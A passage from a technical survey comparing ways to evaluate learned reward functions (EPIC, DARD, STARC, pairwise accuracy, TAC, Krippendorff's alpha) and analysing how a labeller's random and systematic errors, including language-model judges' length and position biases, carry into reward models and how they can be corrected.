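EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so it can reveal differences that a test in one environment would miss. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards that lead a robot along the same route as long as every move succeeds. If the robot sometimes slips, one reward makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff, and the routes differ. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although training policies in the version without slipping would have shown no difference.

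A small EPIC distance also limits regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. If D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ the overall size of the true reward, then

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

The number K describes coverage. At every time step, neither of the two optimal policies may make any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If either policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

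In practice the bound is very loose. With 32 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage can require a K of 4,096. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound on regret is then 1.3 million times D times the size of the reward. If every reward is either 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 40 anyway, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.00003. It does show that regret goes to zero as D does, even in environments with different dynamics. A large D does not guarantee high regret, however. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well and regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

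The main experiment used a maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained reward networks by regression on the true rewards, from comparisons of trajectories, and from demonstrations. A program with access to the true reward produced all the labels and demonstrations. They then computed EPIC with three coverage distributions and trained a new policy on each reward. They also wrote a deceptive reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

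| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance went with a good policy under every coverage distribution, even when the wall was moved. Mirage led to a very poor policy, but its distance was close to zero under two of the three distributions, because random moves rarely reach the deceptive spot and an expert has no reason to go there. Only the mixture, in which the agent gets past the wall and then wanders, exposed the fault. A low EPIC distance can therefore be misleading if the coverage distribution rarely includes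 the transitions where the two rewards differ.

### DARD

The averages in EPIC's canonical form run over random pairs of states, including pairs that no single move connects. This is harmless for a reward written in code. But a neural network has learned only from moves that really happen, so its output for a robot that teleports across the room is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a distance called DARD that replaces the random next states with states drawn from a model of the environment:

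C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. Shaping still cancels out. Some of the moves from S′ to S″ may be impossible, but they are much closer to real moves than jumps between unrelated states are. The last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

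In one experiment, Wulfe and colleagues had an agent cross a scene full of bouncing balls. They took a shaped version of the true reward and replaced its values on impossible moves with noise, which cannot affect any policy. DARD gives a distance of 0 for this change, but EPIC gives 0.64, nearly the value for unrelated rewards. A network fitted closely to the shaped reward had a distance of 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD, and the policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the shaped reward itself. The example somewhat favours DARD, because the researchers chose input features that make the network especially unreliable on impossible moves.

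In a second environment, a simulated arm reaches for a target. The policy trained on a regression network earned a true return of 82, while the policy trained on a network fitted to comparisons earned 33. Under EPIC, the comparison network is slightly closer to the true reward than the regression network (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranks them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression network and 0.064 for the comparison network, although this gap looks small next to the difference in return. When the coverage distribution uses expert moves, the regression network's DARD distance is 0.184, far more than the comparison network's distance with random moves. A DARD value therefore means little on its own and is comparable only with values that use the same coverage distribution.

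DARD also works poorly when nearby moves earn almost the same reward, because subtracting their rewards then leaves mostly the network's noise. This happens, for example, when a robot takes many tiny steps and its reward is the negative of its distance to the goal.

### STARC

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions, introduced by Skalse and colleagues. These distances use the environment's dynamics and ignore every change to a reward function that leaves its ranking of policies intact, including the redistribution of reward over an action's possible next states. To compute one, you canonicalise both reward functions, normalise them and measure the distance between the results.

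One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy, such as choosing actions at random, and work out V(s), the return it can expect from each state. The canonical reward is

c(R)(s, a) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

An action's canonical reward is how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy would do in the same state. For example, suppose the fixed policy for the coffee robot chooses the carpet, the tiles and giving up equally often. Under the plain reward, these options are worth 9, 6.5 and 4, with an average of 6.5, so their canonical rewards are 2.5, 0 and −2.5. Under the disguised reward, which ranks them in the same order, they are worth 16, 11 and 6, with an average of 11, so their canonical rewards are 5, 0 and −5. All later moves get a canonical reward of zero because the robot has no more choices to make.

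Normalising divides each list by its size. Using Euclidean length, the sizes are 3.54 and 7.07, and both lists become 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The last step measures the distance between the normalised lists, which is zero.

EPIC would treat these rewards as different because it doesn't remove the redistribution of reward between full and spilled cups. This helps if the robot might later get the lid, which makes different routes optimal under the two rewards.

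If the robot in the five-run example picks one run, there are no later steps to shape. Canonicalising then subtracts the average from each row, and the Euclidean distance between the normalised rows is 0.56, exactly twice the Pearson distance. EPIC and STARC disagree only when actions have consequences that a reward function can count in different ways.

The main theoretical advantage of STARC is that it bounds regret from both sides. Take any two policies such that the learned reward rates the second at least as highly as the first. A designer who trusts the learned reward would accept a switch from the first policy to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true return lost in such a switch is at most

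U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that some switch of this kind always loses at least L times the same product, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. These proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

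The worst case over all policies can be much worse than a list of trajectories suggests. In the five-run example, switching from A to B loses 2 points of true return. But a policy can also choose at random. Suppose the robot switches from always doing A to doing B two-thirds of the time and E one-third. The average learned return stays at 4, so the two policies are equally good under the learned reward. The average true return falls from 10 to 5.3, a loss of nearly half the range between the best and worst runs.

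Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form. Its bound is relative to the size of the reward function, which can be enormous even when policies differ very little in the reward they can obtain. Suppose two rewards both assign a million to the same impossible move, while on every possible move one is the negative of the other, with values between −1 and 1. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible move, the shared million dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance is almost zero, yet the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Other pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance but rank policies identically in every environment. DARD has no proven regret bound, and impossible moves can still affect it. For example, in a three-state loop where the agent cannot influence its next state, two rewards that differ only on impossible moves have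 a positive DARD distance.

To compare the distances empirically, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and computed the regret for 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of size and distance measures matters more for EPIC's canonical form, where one combination based on the largest entries lowered the correlation to 0.052. Because the rewards were random, the results are little evidence about the particular errors that trained networks make.

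STARC and DARD need the environment's dynamics, at least in the form of a simulator or a learned model that can supply next states, while EPIC needs only a sample of transitions. A STARC distance also applies to only one environment, so anyone who plans to use the reward elsewhere has to recompute the distance with transitions from the new environment.

The distance can be calculated exactly only in small environments, and estimates can be poor. On the arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, where the correct distance is 0. They attribute this to sampling noise, which always increases the distance. The other rewards still came out in a sensible order, from 1.26 for a reward with an extra target to 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. But Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked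 Policy Alignment*, found a wrong order on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The estimated STARC distance was 0.67 for a shaped version of the true reward, but only 0.25 for a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal.

### What papers on AI feedback report

EPIC and STARC seem to be rare in work on language-model feedback. In their survey, Yu and colleagues describe a trained policy's performance as the widely adopted test. Lee and colleagues relied on human judgments of the labels and summaries, and Klissarov and colleagues used NetHack scores.

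Two papers from 2026 compute EPIC for related methods that involve no reward model trained on a language model's labels. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes the reward as Python code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On ten robot-arm tasks, the written rewards had average distances of 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four locomotion and reaching tasks, the distances were 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Revision improved the policies but did not generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. The distance also did not predict the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08. One possible reason is that the transitions came only from competent policies, the same kind of narrow coverage that failed to expose Mirage.

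In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) used as the reward the similarity between a vision-language model's encoding of a camera image and its encoding of a written goal. They first trained the model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. They then fine-tuned it without true rewards, for example by teaching it that a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right by the same angle deserve the same score. After this fine-tuning, EPIC distances across four tasks had fallen from 0.30–0.43 to 0.23–0.31. An unmodified model would have started with larger distances.

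For language models that earn one reward per response, the canonical form is each score minus the average score for the same prompt. Skipping this step can badly distort a correlation. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have true scores of 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard prompt have true scores of 2 and 1. A reward model that scores them 8, 9, 1 and 2 ranks the worse response higher on both prompts. But the correlation across all four responses is 0.96, because the reward model gives higher scores to the responses to the easy prompt. Once the averages are subtracted, the correlation is −1.

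### Accuracy, rank correlation and agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. The five runs make ten pairs, and the learned reward misorders only two of them (A and B, D and E), so its accuracy is 80%. This figure depends heavily on which pairs the test includes. Accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, on the four pairs of neighbours in the true ranking, and 100% on the other six. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same reward model very different accuracies even if neither contains a mistake.

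The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) uses the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two sources put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the first source, and Y is the number tied only in the second. The five runs have no ties, so TAC is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the learned reward gave both A and B a return of 4, P would still be 8, but Q and X would both be 1. TAC would then rise to 7/√(10 × 9) ≈ 0.74, because a tie lowers it less than a reversal does.

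TAC can compare two reward functions, or a reward function with a person's ranking, and the options compared can include gambles. Suppose a self-driving car's return is 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs of options, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

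Muslimani and colleagues prove that scaling the reward never affects TAC, and that shaping doesn't affect it in tasks without an end if the items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. In a small grid world, TAC values from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with values from 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many. They also tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions.

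Accuracy and TAC use only the order of the returns, so they don't measure how much return a mistake loses. If the true returns were 10, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, accuracy would still be 80% and TAC 0.6, but choosing B over A would lose 9 points instead of 2.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the answers were shuffled. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are harmless and a judge calls all of them harmless. The judge is right 90% of the time, but alpha is −0.05, which reflects that the verdicts contain no information about which responses are harmful.

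For the five runs, we can treat the two rewards as judges that each pick a winner from every pair. They disagree on 20% of pairs. If half of the 20 choices favor the run listed first, two choices drawn at random differ 53% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. When the choices are this balanced, alpha adds almost no information beyond TAC.

Alpha also has a version for numerical scores, which is sensitive to scale because it uses squared differences. It gives 0.45 for the two rows of returns. Doubling the learned returns raises it to 0.80, although their ranking stays the same. This version suits two judges who use the same rating scale, but not a reward model whose scale is arbitrary.

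The correlation of returns reflects the size of the gaps, but one extreme case can dominate it. Suppose a learned reward scores the five runs exactly backwards, at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and both rewards give −1,000 to a sixth run that ends in a crash. The correlation is 0.9998, while the accuracy is 33% and TAC is −0.33. Shaping can also distort the correlation if runs start in different places. On the point-on-a-line problem, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between the returns of two equivalent rewards, because the shaping potentials added a different amount for each starting position.

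Of these measures, only the return of a retrained policy tests behaviour directly. A perfect optimiser of the learned reward would choose B, which has a true return of 8, so the regret is 2. But a learned reward that ranks A first and the other four runs in reverse order has zero regret despite an accuracy of 40%.

| Measure | Five-run example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | The cost of each mistake, and how hard the pairs are |
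| TAC | 0.6 | The cost of each mistake |
| Krippendorff's alpha, on pairs | 0.62 | The cost of each mistake |
| Pearson correlation of returns | 0.84 | Errors among ordinary runs when one run is extreme |
| Regret of the top choice | 2 | Errors below the top, and learning failures that look like reward errors |
| EPIC distance | 0.28 | Errors outside the coverage distribution |
| STARC distance | 0.56 | Differences that appear only when the environment changes |

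### When no ground truth is available

All these measures need something to compare the learned reward with. If the true reward is expensive to consult, as when it requires expert judgment, Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting one large data set and training a good proxy on it. The proxy's distance from the true reward still has to be established. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if that distance is at most 0.05, a reward model within 0.1 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward.

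They also suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and looking for clusters of similar models, since these are more likely to be right. Similarity is weaker evidence when one language model produced all the labels, because the reward models may all have learned its mistakes.

TAC can use a person's ranking of some trajectories in place of the true reward. Wang and colleagues argue that ranking single pairs is too coarse, and try to extract more information from the same comparisons. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient starts with pairs of trajectories that share a starting state, one preferred and one rejected. It depends on the assumption that all the preferred trajectories come from a policy that is optimal under the unknown true reward.

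The method first estimates from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to this expert. It then trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories and improves it in steps. Each step multiplies the probability of an action by exp(Â/α), where Â is the action's estimated value minus the current policy's average and α sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same kind of tilting that a KL penalty produces. The resulting series of policies should go from bad to good. The candidate reward model ranks these policies by their returns in fresh runs, and the score is the correlation between this ranking and their order in the series, averaged over starting states. For the ranks in the five-run example, this correlation would be 0.8.

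Wang and colleagues tested the score on rewards of known quality, in HalfCheetah and in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

| Reward | Score, key and door | Score, HalfCheetah | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Shaped true reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
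| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

TAC did not separate the first four rewards because it was computed only on easy pairs, each with one expert run and one mediocre run. Muslimani and colleagues recommend more varied trajectories, which might have separated these rewards. A constant reward probably scored strongly negative in the key-and-door task because a better agent finishes sooner and collects the constant fewer times.

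With few comparisons, the estimates of the expert's values become unreliable and the series may no longer go from bad to good. Wang and colleagues also caution that a high score doesn't show that a reward model is adequate outside the situations the trajectories cover. The assumption that the expert is optimal is harder to defend when a language model chose the preferred trajectories. If the language model prefers the wrong ones, the whole series leads towards the wrong behaviour, and a reward model that has learned the language model's mistakes will get a high score.

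## What does training a reward model do to the labeller's errors?

If a labeller gets one comparison in five wrong, a reward model trained on its labels can become more accurate than the labeller, or it can learn the same mistakes. The outcome depends mainly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

Take two responses whose true scores differ by g, and write σ(g) for the probability that the labeller prefers the better one under the Bradley–Terry model. Now suppose that some random fault also reverses each label with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The better response wins if the labeller prefers it and the label survives, or if the labeller prefers the other one and the label flips:

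p = (1 − e) · σ(g) + e · (1 − σ(g)) = e + (1 − 2e) · σ(g)

With enough labels, the reward model's predicted probability approaches p, so the gap it learns approaches ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows the result for e = 0.2.

| True gap | Probability without flips | Probability with flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.796 | 1.36 |
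| 10 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.39 |

The learned reward gaps stay in the right order as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but they don't all shrink in proportion. Small gaps are multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 at the 20% error rate here. Large gaps cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, because the labeller picks even an overwhelmingly better response only 80% of the time.

Ranking rewards in the right order is enough for picking the better of two responses, but an agent that adds up rewards over many steps also needs them in the right proportions. Suppose the labels compare single steps with a step worth nothing. One step worth 5 is better than two steps worth 2 each, which total 4. After training on the flipped labels, the learned reward is 1.36 for the single step and about 2 in total for the other two, so the agent wrongly chooses the two steps.

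An engineer who knows the flip rate e can correct for it by fitting e + (1 − 2e) · σ(gap) to the labels instead of σ(gap). Christiano and colleagues correct for random answers in this way, with e = 0.05. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares several newer losses for noisy labels, using data sets in which the researchers deliberately flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. A correction that assumes the same flip rate for every pair can fail if real errors are more common on certain kinds of pairs.

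Trained networks follow the derivation only roughly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in a set of 160,800 human comparisons and trained two reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters reached that point at 33%. The formula predicts 25% for small gaps and less for large ones, so the larger model kept more of the gap than an exact fit would have.

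Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points, but the model reversed its preference on 11% of those pairs compared with the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy changed little because the reversals that raised it nearly cancelled those that lowered it. Some reversals might have happened with any retraining. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which uses graded labels, reports that accuracy was similarly resilient, at 76% with half of the training labels replaced by arbitrary ones and 72% with three quarters replaced.

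Random errors can also give the reward model a bias that the labels don't contain. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The network apparently relied more on superficial features because the labels carried a weaker signal about quality.

Labelling errors do more harm on close pairs. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%, about as many as random swaps did. A language model's errors probably fall mostly on close pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers and had typed decision models judge the pairs. These models return a probability for each allowed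 verdict instead of text. Most cues reversed 30% of the verdicts a model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

### More labels do not remove a consistent error

Suppose the labeller likes long responses and adds 0.4 to a response's score for every extra 100 words. A short response has a true reward 0.5 higher than a long one, but the long one has 200 more words, so the labeller scores it 0.3 higher. The labeller prefers the long response 57% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of −0.3 instead of 0.5. More labels make this wrong ranking more likely. With 100 labels on this pair, there is about a 5% chance that most of them favour the better response, and with 10,000 there is practically none.

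Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a general version of this. Training adjusts the reward model in small steps, each computed from a batch of labels. If all N labels in the batch come from a biased labeller, the expected squared error of the step is

B² + V/N

B is the distance between the average step from the labeller's labels and the average step that correct labels would produce. V measures how much the step varies from one label to another. Adding labels reduces only the second term.

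Even a small bias can tilt a policy strongly towards one response if the KL penalty is weak. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about human raters, gives an example where raising the preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 moves the fitted gap from 0 to 0.12, which is enough to have this effect. But some consistent errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in the ratings left accuracy almost unchanged, presumably because it didn't favour any particular kind of response.

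*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured the biases of twelve language models on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, which people had also compared. The models chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. In judgements of overall quality, the difference disappeared when the two responses had similar lengths and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length itself may explain only part of the difference. In nine of twelve pairings, a model also favoured responses from its own family by 5.2 to 11.0 points, compared with people and other models.

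The order of the responses also affected the models' choices. When shown each pair in both orders, the models on average chose the first response both times for 15.0% of pairs and the second response both times for 4.2%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response both times for 46% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 2%.

Newer labellers have different biases from older ones. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts change when a cue is varied than when the same question is repeated. Swapping the two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two models from 2024, but at most 6% for five models from 2026. The 2026 models also penalise padding, even in the better answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. They are no less sensitive to emotional tone than the older models. A correction designed for one generation of labellers, such as a penalty on length, could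 therefore worsen the errors of the next.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four trained reward models, like language-model judges, favoured responses with such features more often than people did. This kind of bias is hard to remove from the data because the features often accompany real quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work on two methods that made rewards depend less on length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

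### Confidence in place of importance

Even correct labels can mislead the agent, because a single comparison does not show how much better one outcome is. Suppose that arriving one step sooner is worth 0.1 to the coffee robot's owner, and a full cup is worth 10 more than a spilled one. A consistent labeller always prefers the earlier arrival when the cups are equally full, and the full cup when the arrival times are equal. The labels are equally consistent in both cases, so training may well produce the same reward gap for both, say 3.

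The robot finds a shortcut that saves one step but spills the coffee 5% of the time. The shortcut changes the expected return by 0.1 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.4 under the true reward but by 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.85 under the learned reward, so the robot takes it.

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a labeller whose answers vary, and defines its confidence c in a ranking as the share of repeated queries that produce that ranking. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers gives a reward gap of ln(c/(1 − c)) between the two options. The gap is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.2 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. Its size therefore reflects how sure the labeller is, which can differ from how much the choice matters. For example, a labeller can be sure which of two routes is a step shorter but unsure whether a dose of insulin is dangerous.

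A reward model fitted to many items does recover some information about the size of the differences in reward, since the item at the top of a long chain of comparisons has to score well above the one at the bottom. But the length of the chain depends on which items the data set happens to include.

The answer probabilities that Lee and colleagues used as labels also express confidence, and they can carry biases that don't affect the verdicts. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, four kinds of cue often shifted a typical decision model's probability without changing its verdict. The cues included a fake citation and a claim that most people prefer one answer, and each caused such a shift of more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts.

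*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks annotators directly which of two preferences is stronger. Randomly flipping half of these extra labels, which turns them into pure noise, lowered the trained policies' win rates, so the labels contained useful information.

### When averaging helps

Lin and colleagues also measured how label errors pass into the reward model. Four language models ranked successive states in grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal with zero, one or two locked doors in the way. The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs that each labeller ranked correctly, then the share for the reward model trained on its labels. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are of historical interest.

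| Labeller | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The reward model was never less accurate than its labeller and was often much more accurate. It has to give each state a single score, and it tends to give similar states similar scores, so a wrong label on one pair is outweighed if the labels on similar pairs are mostly right.

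Training cannot average out a mistake that neighbouring labels share. A labeller that doesn't account for the agent needing a key will be wrong about every step towards the key. Shared errors like this may explain why training on Llama-3 8B's labels gained only one point in the world with one locked door. The 3,500 labels may also have been too few for errors to average out, since they were barely better than chance.

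Asking the same question several times is another way to average out errors. If each answer is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 5 answers is right 68% of the time and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. Lin and colleagues simulated this by making up to ten copies of the correct labels and adding separate random errors to each. When 60% of the labels in each copy were correct, using ten copies raised the agent's return from 0 to nearly the optimum.

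Real labellers tend to repeat their mistakes. On questions from public preference data, the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested picked the reference answer 72 to 80% of the time, but gave the same verdict 91 to 98% of the time when asked again. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 80% of the time and repeated 96.4% of its verdicts. If its errors were independent, two of its answers to the same question would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Voting over repeated answers can correct errors only on pairs where the answer varies, so it could raise this model's accuracy by at most 3.6 points. Repeated queries are more useful with an inconsistent labeller. Asking Mixtral five times about each pair helped Lin and colleagues' agents learn faster.

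Asking several models is of limited help because they make many of the same mistakes. Among the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, when one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, against an overall error rate of 38%. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of these shared errors may be the annotator's. The five judges' majority vote was slightly worse than the best single judge. Adding the seven weaker judges to the vote lowered its macro-F1, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight, from 48.9 to 45.7.

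### Discarding doubtful labels and adding trusted ones

An engineer can discard pairs on which the labeller contradicts itself. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of written descriptions of a simulated robot arm's movements, once in each order, and discarded a pair if the two answers conflicted. Across four tasks, this raised label accuracy from 60–66% to 65–72% but removed 34–38% of the pairs.

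On the button-pressing task, 100 pairs would have given about 63 right labels and 37 wrong ones without the check. With it, about 46 right and 17 wrong labels remained. The discarded labels were therefore right about half the time, and nearly half of the wrong labels passed the check because the model made the same mistake in both orders. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate training runs.

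Discarding conflicting answers also removes information about the size of the gap between two items. A conflict may mean that the items are nearly equal, so labelling them a tie is correct and keeps the learned gap small. It may also mean that the labeller cannot tell which is better, and a tie then wrongly teaches the reward model that a good item and a bad one are equal. Tu and colleagues tried both discarding conflicts and labelling them as ties. Discarding worked better because the labeller struggled to judge the arm's clumsy movements early in training. Lin and colleagues kept the conflicting answers and used differences between scores as the reward, so an uncertain comparison produces almost no reward.

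Another remedy is to use a small number of trusted labels where the other labels are most doubtful. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ROVED. A small vision-language model labels pairs of robot movements by how well the camera images match a written goal. ROVED compares each label with the reward model's current prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below 0.001. It sends some of the cases in between to an oracle, a trusted source that can be a person or a large vision-language model. The oracle's answers train the reward model and also fine-tune the small labeller.

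On eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched the success rate of a standard method with 50 to 80% fewer oracle labels. Sending randomly chosen pairs to the oracle worked less well, and without fine-tuning the labeller, success rose at first and then fell. Ghosh and colleagues report task success but not how closely the reward model matches the true reward. Their filter relies on the observation that networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, which is plausible for scattered errors. If the labeller makes the same mistake everywhere, the reward model will learn it early and its predictions will match the wrong labels. The filter will then keep those labels, and only the oracle's labels can correct the mistake.

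Frankel and colleagues use trusted labels to estimate the labeller's bias. Some pairs get both a trusted label and one from the labeller, and the difference between the two shows which way the labeller errs. Training then subtracts a fraction a of this bias, which leaves (1 − a)B. Full correction would remove the bias but add a lot of noise, because the estimate rests on only n trusted labels. With plenty of cheap labels, the best compromise is

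a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the variation in the trusted labels' training signal that the labeller's signal cannot account for. The fraction is close to 1 for a badly biased labeller and close to 0 for a good one.

The method was tested on a reward model trained on trusted labels for 5% of the pairs and labels from one of four weaker models for the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

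| Labeller's agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | With bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Once the labeller's agreement fell to 66%, pooling all the labels without correction was worse than discarding the cheap ones. The last column needs some caution because the corrected model gained five points even from a labeller no better than chance, so part of the improvement must come from something other than the labeller's judgment.

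With many trusted labels, one can train the labeller itself. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. Without further training, the model agreed with the reference labels of UltraFeedback, a large preference data set, 52% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the model reasoned first and voted over 32 attempts, and to about 74% after training on some 61,000 labelled pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs did equally well on this data set, but the trained labeller did better on unfamiliar prompts.

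The trusted labels can be wrong too. UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, and Wu describes a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months after the data set's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

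## How closely do the learned rewards follow a known reward in simulated tasks?

Few papers on AI feedback compare the learned reward directly with a programmed one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill do so for Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that learns a reward from a language model's comparisons without running the simulator.

### How EARS builds a reward

In the first stage of EARS, Gemini 3 Pro chooses what the reward should measure. It plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator in a conversation that follows a fixed series of prompts. The model lists possible aims, drops those that the simulator's observations cannot measure, and writes a short Python function, called a feature, for each of the rest. In the pandemic task, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. The model also estimates the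 lowest and highest total that each feature could reach in an episode. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the second stage has to find only a few weights.

To find them, EARS makes up trajectories. Each is a list of feature totals drawn at random from the estimated ranges, and may be impossible for any policy to produce. EARS pairs trajectories that differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect a labeller to judge such pairs more reliably. Gemini reads a description of the intended reward and picks the better trajectory. EARS asks Gemini three times about each pair and takes the majority answer.

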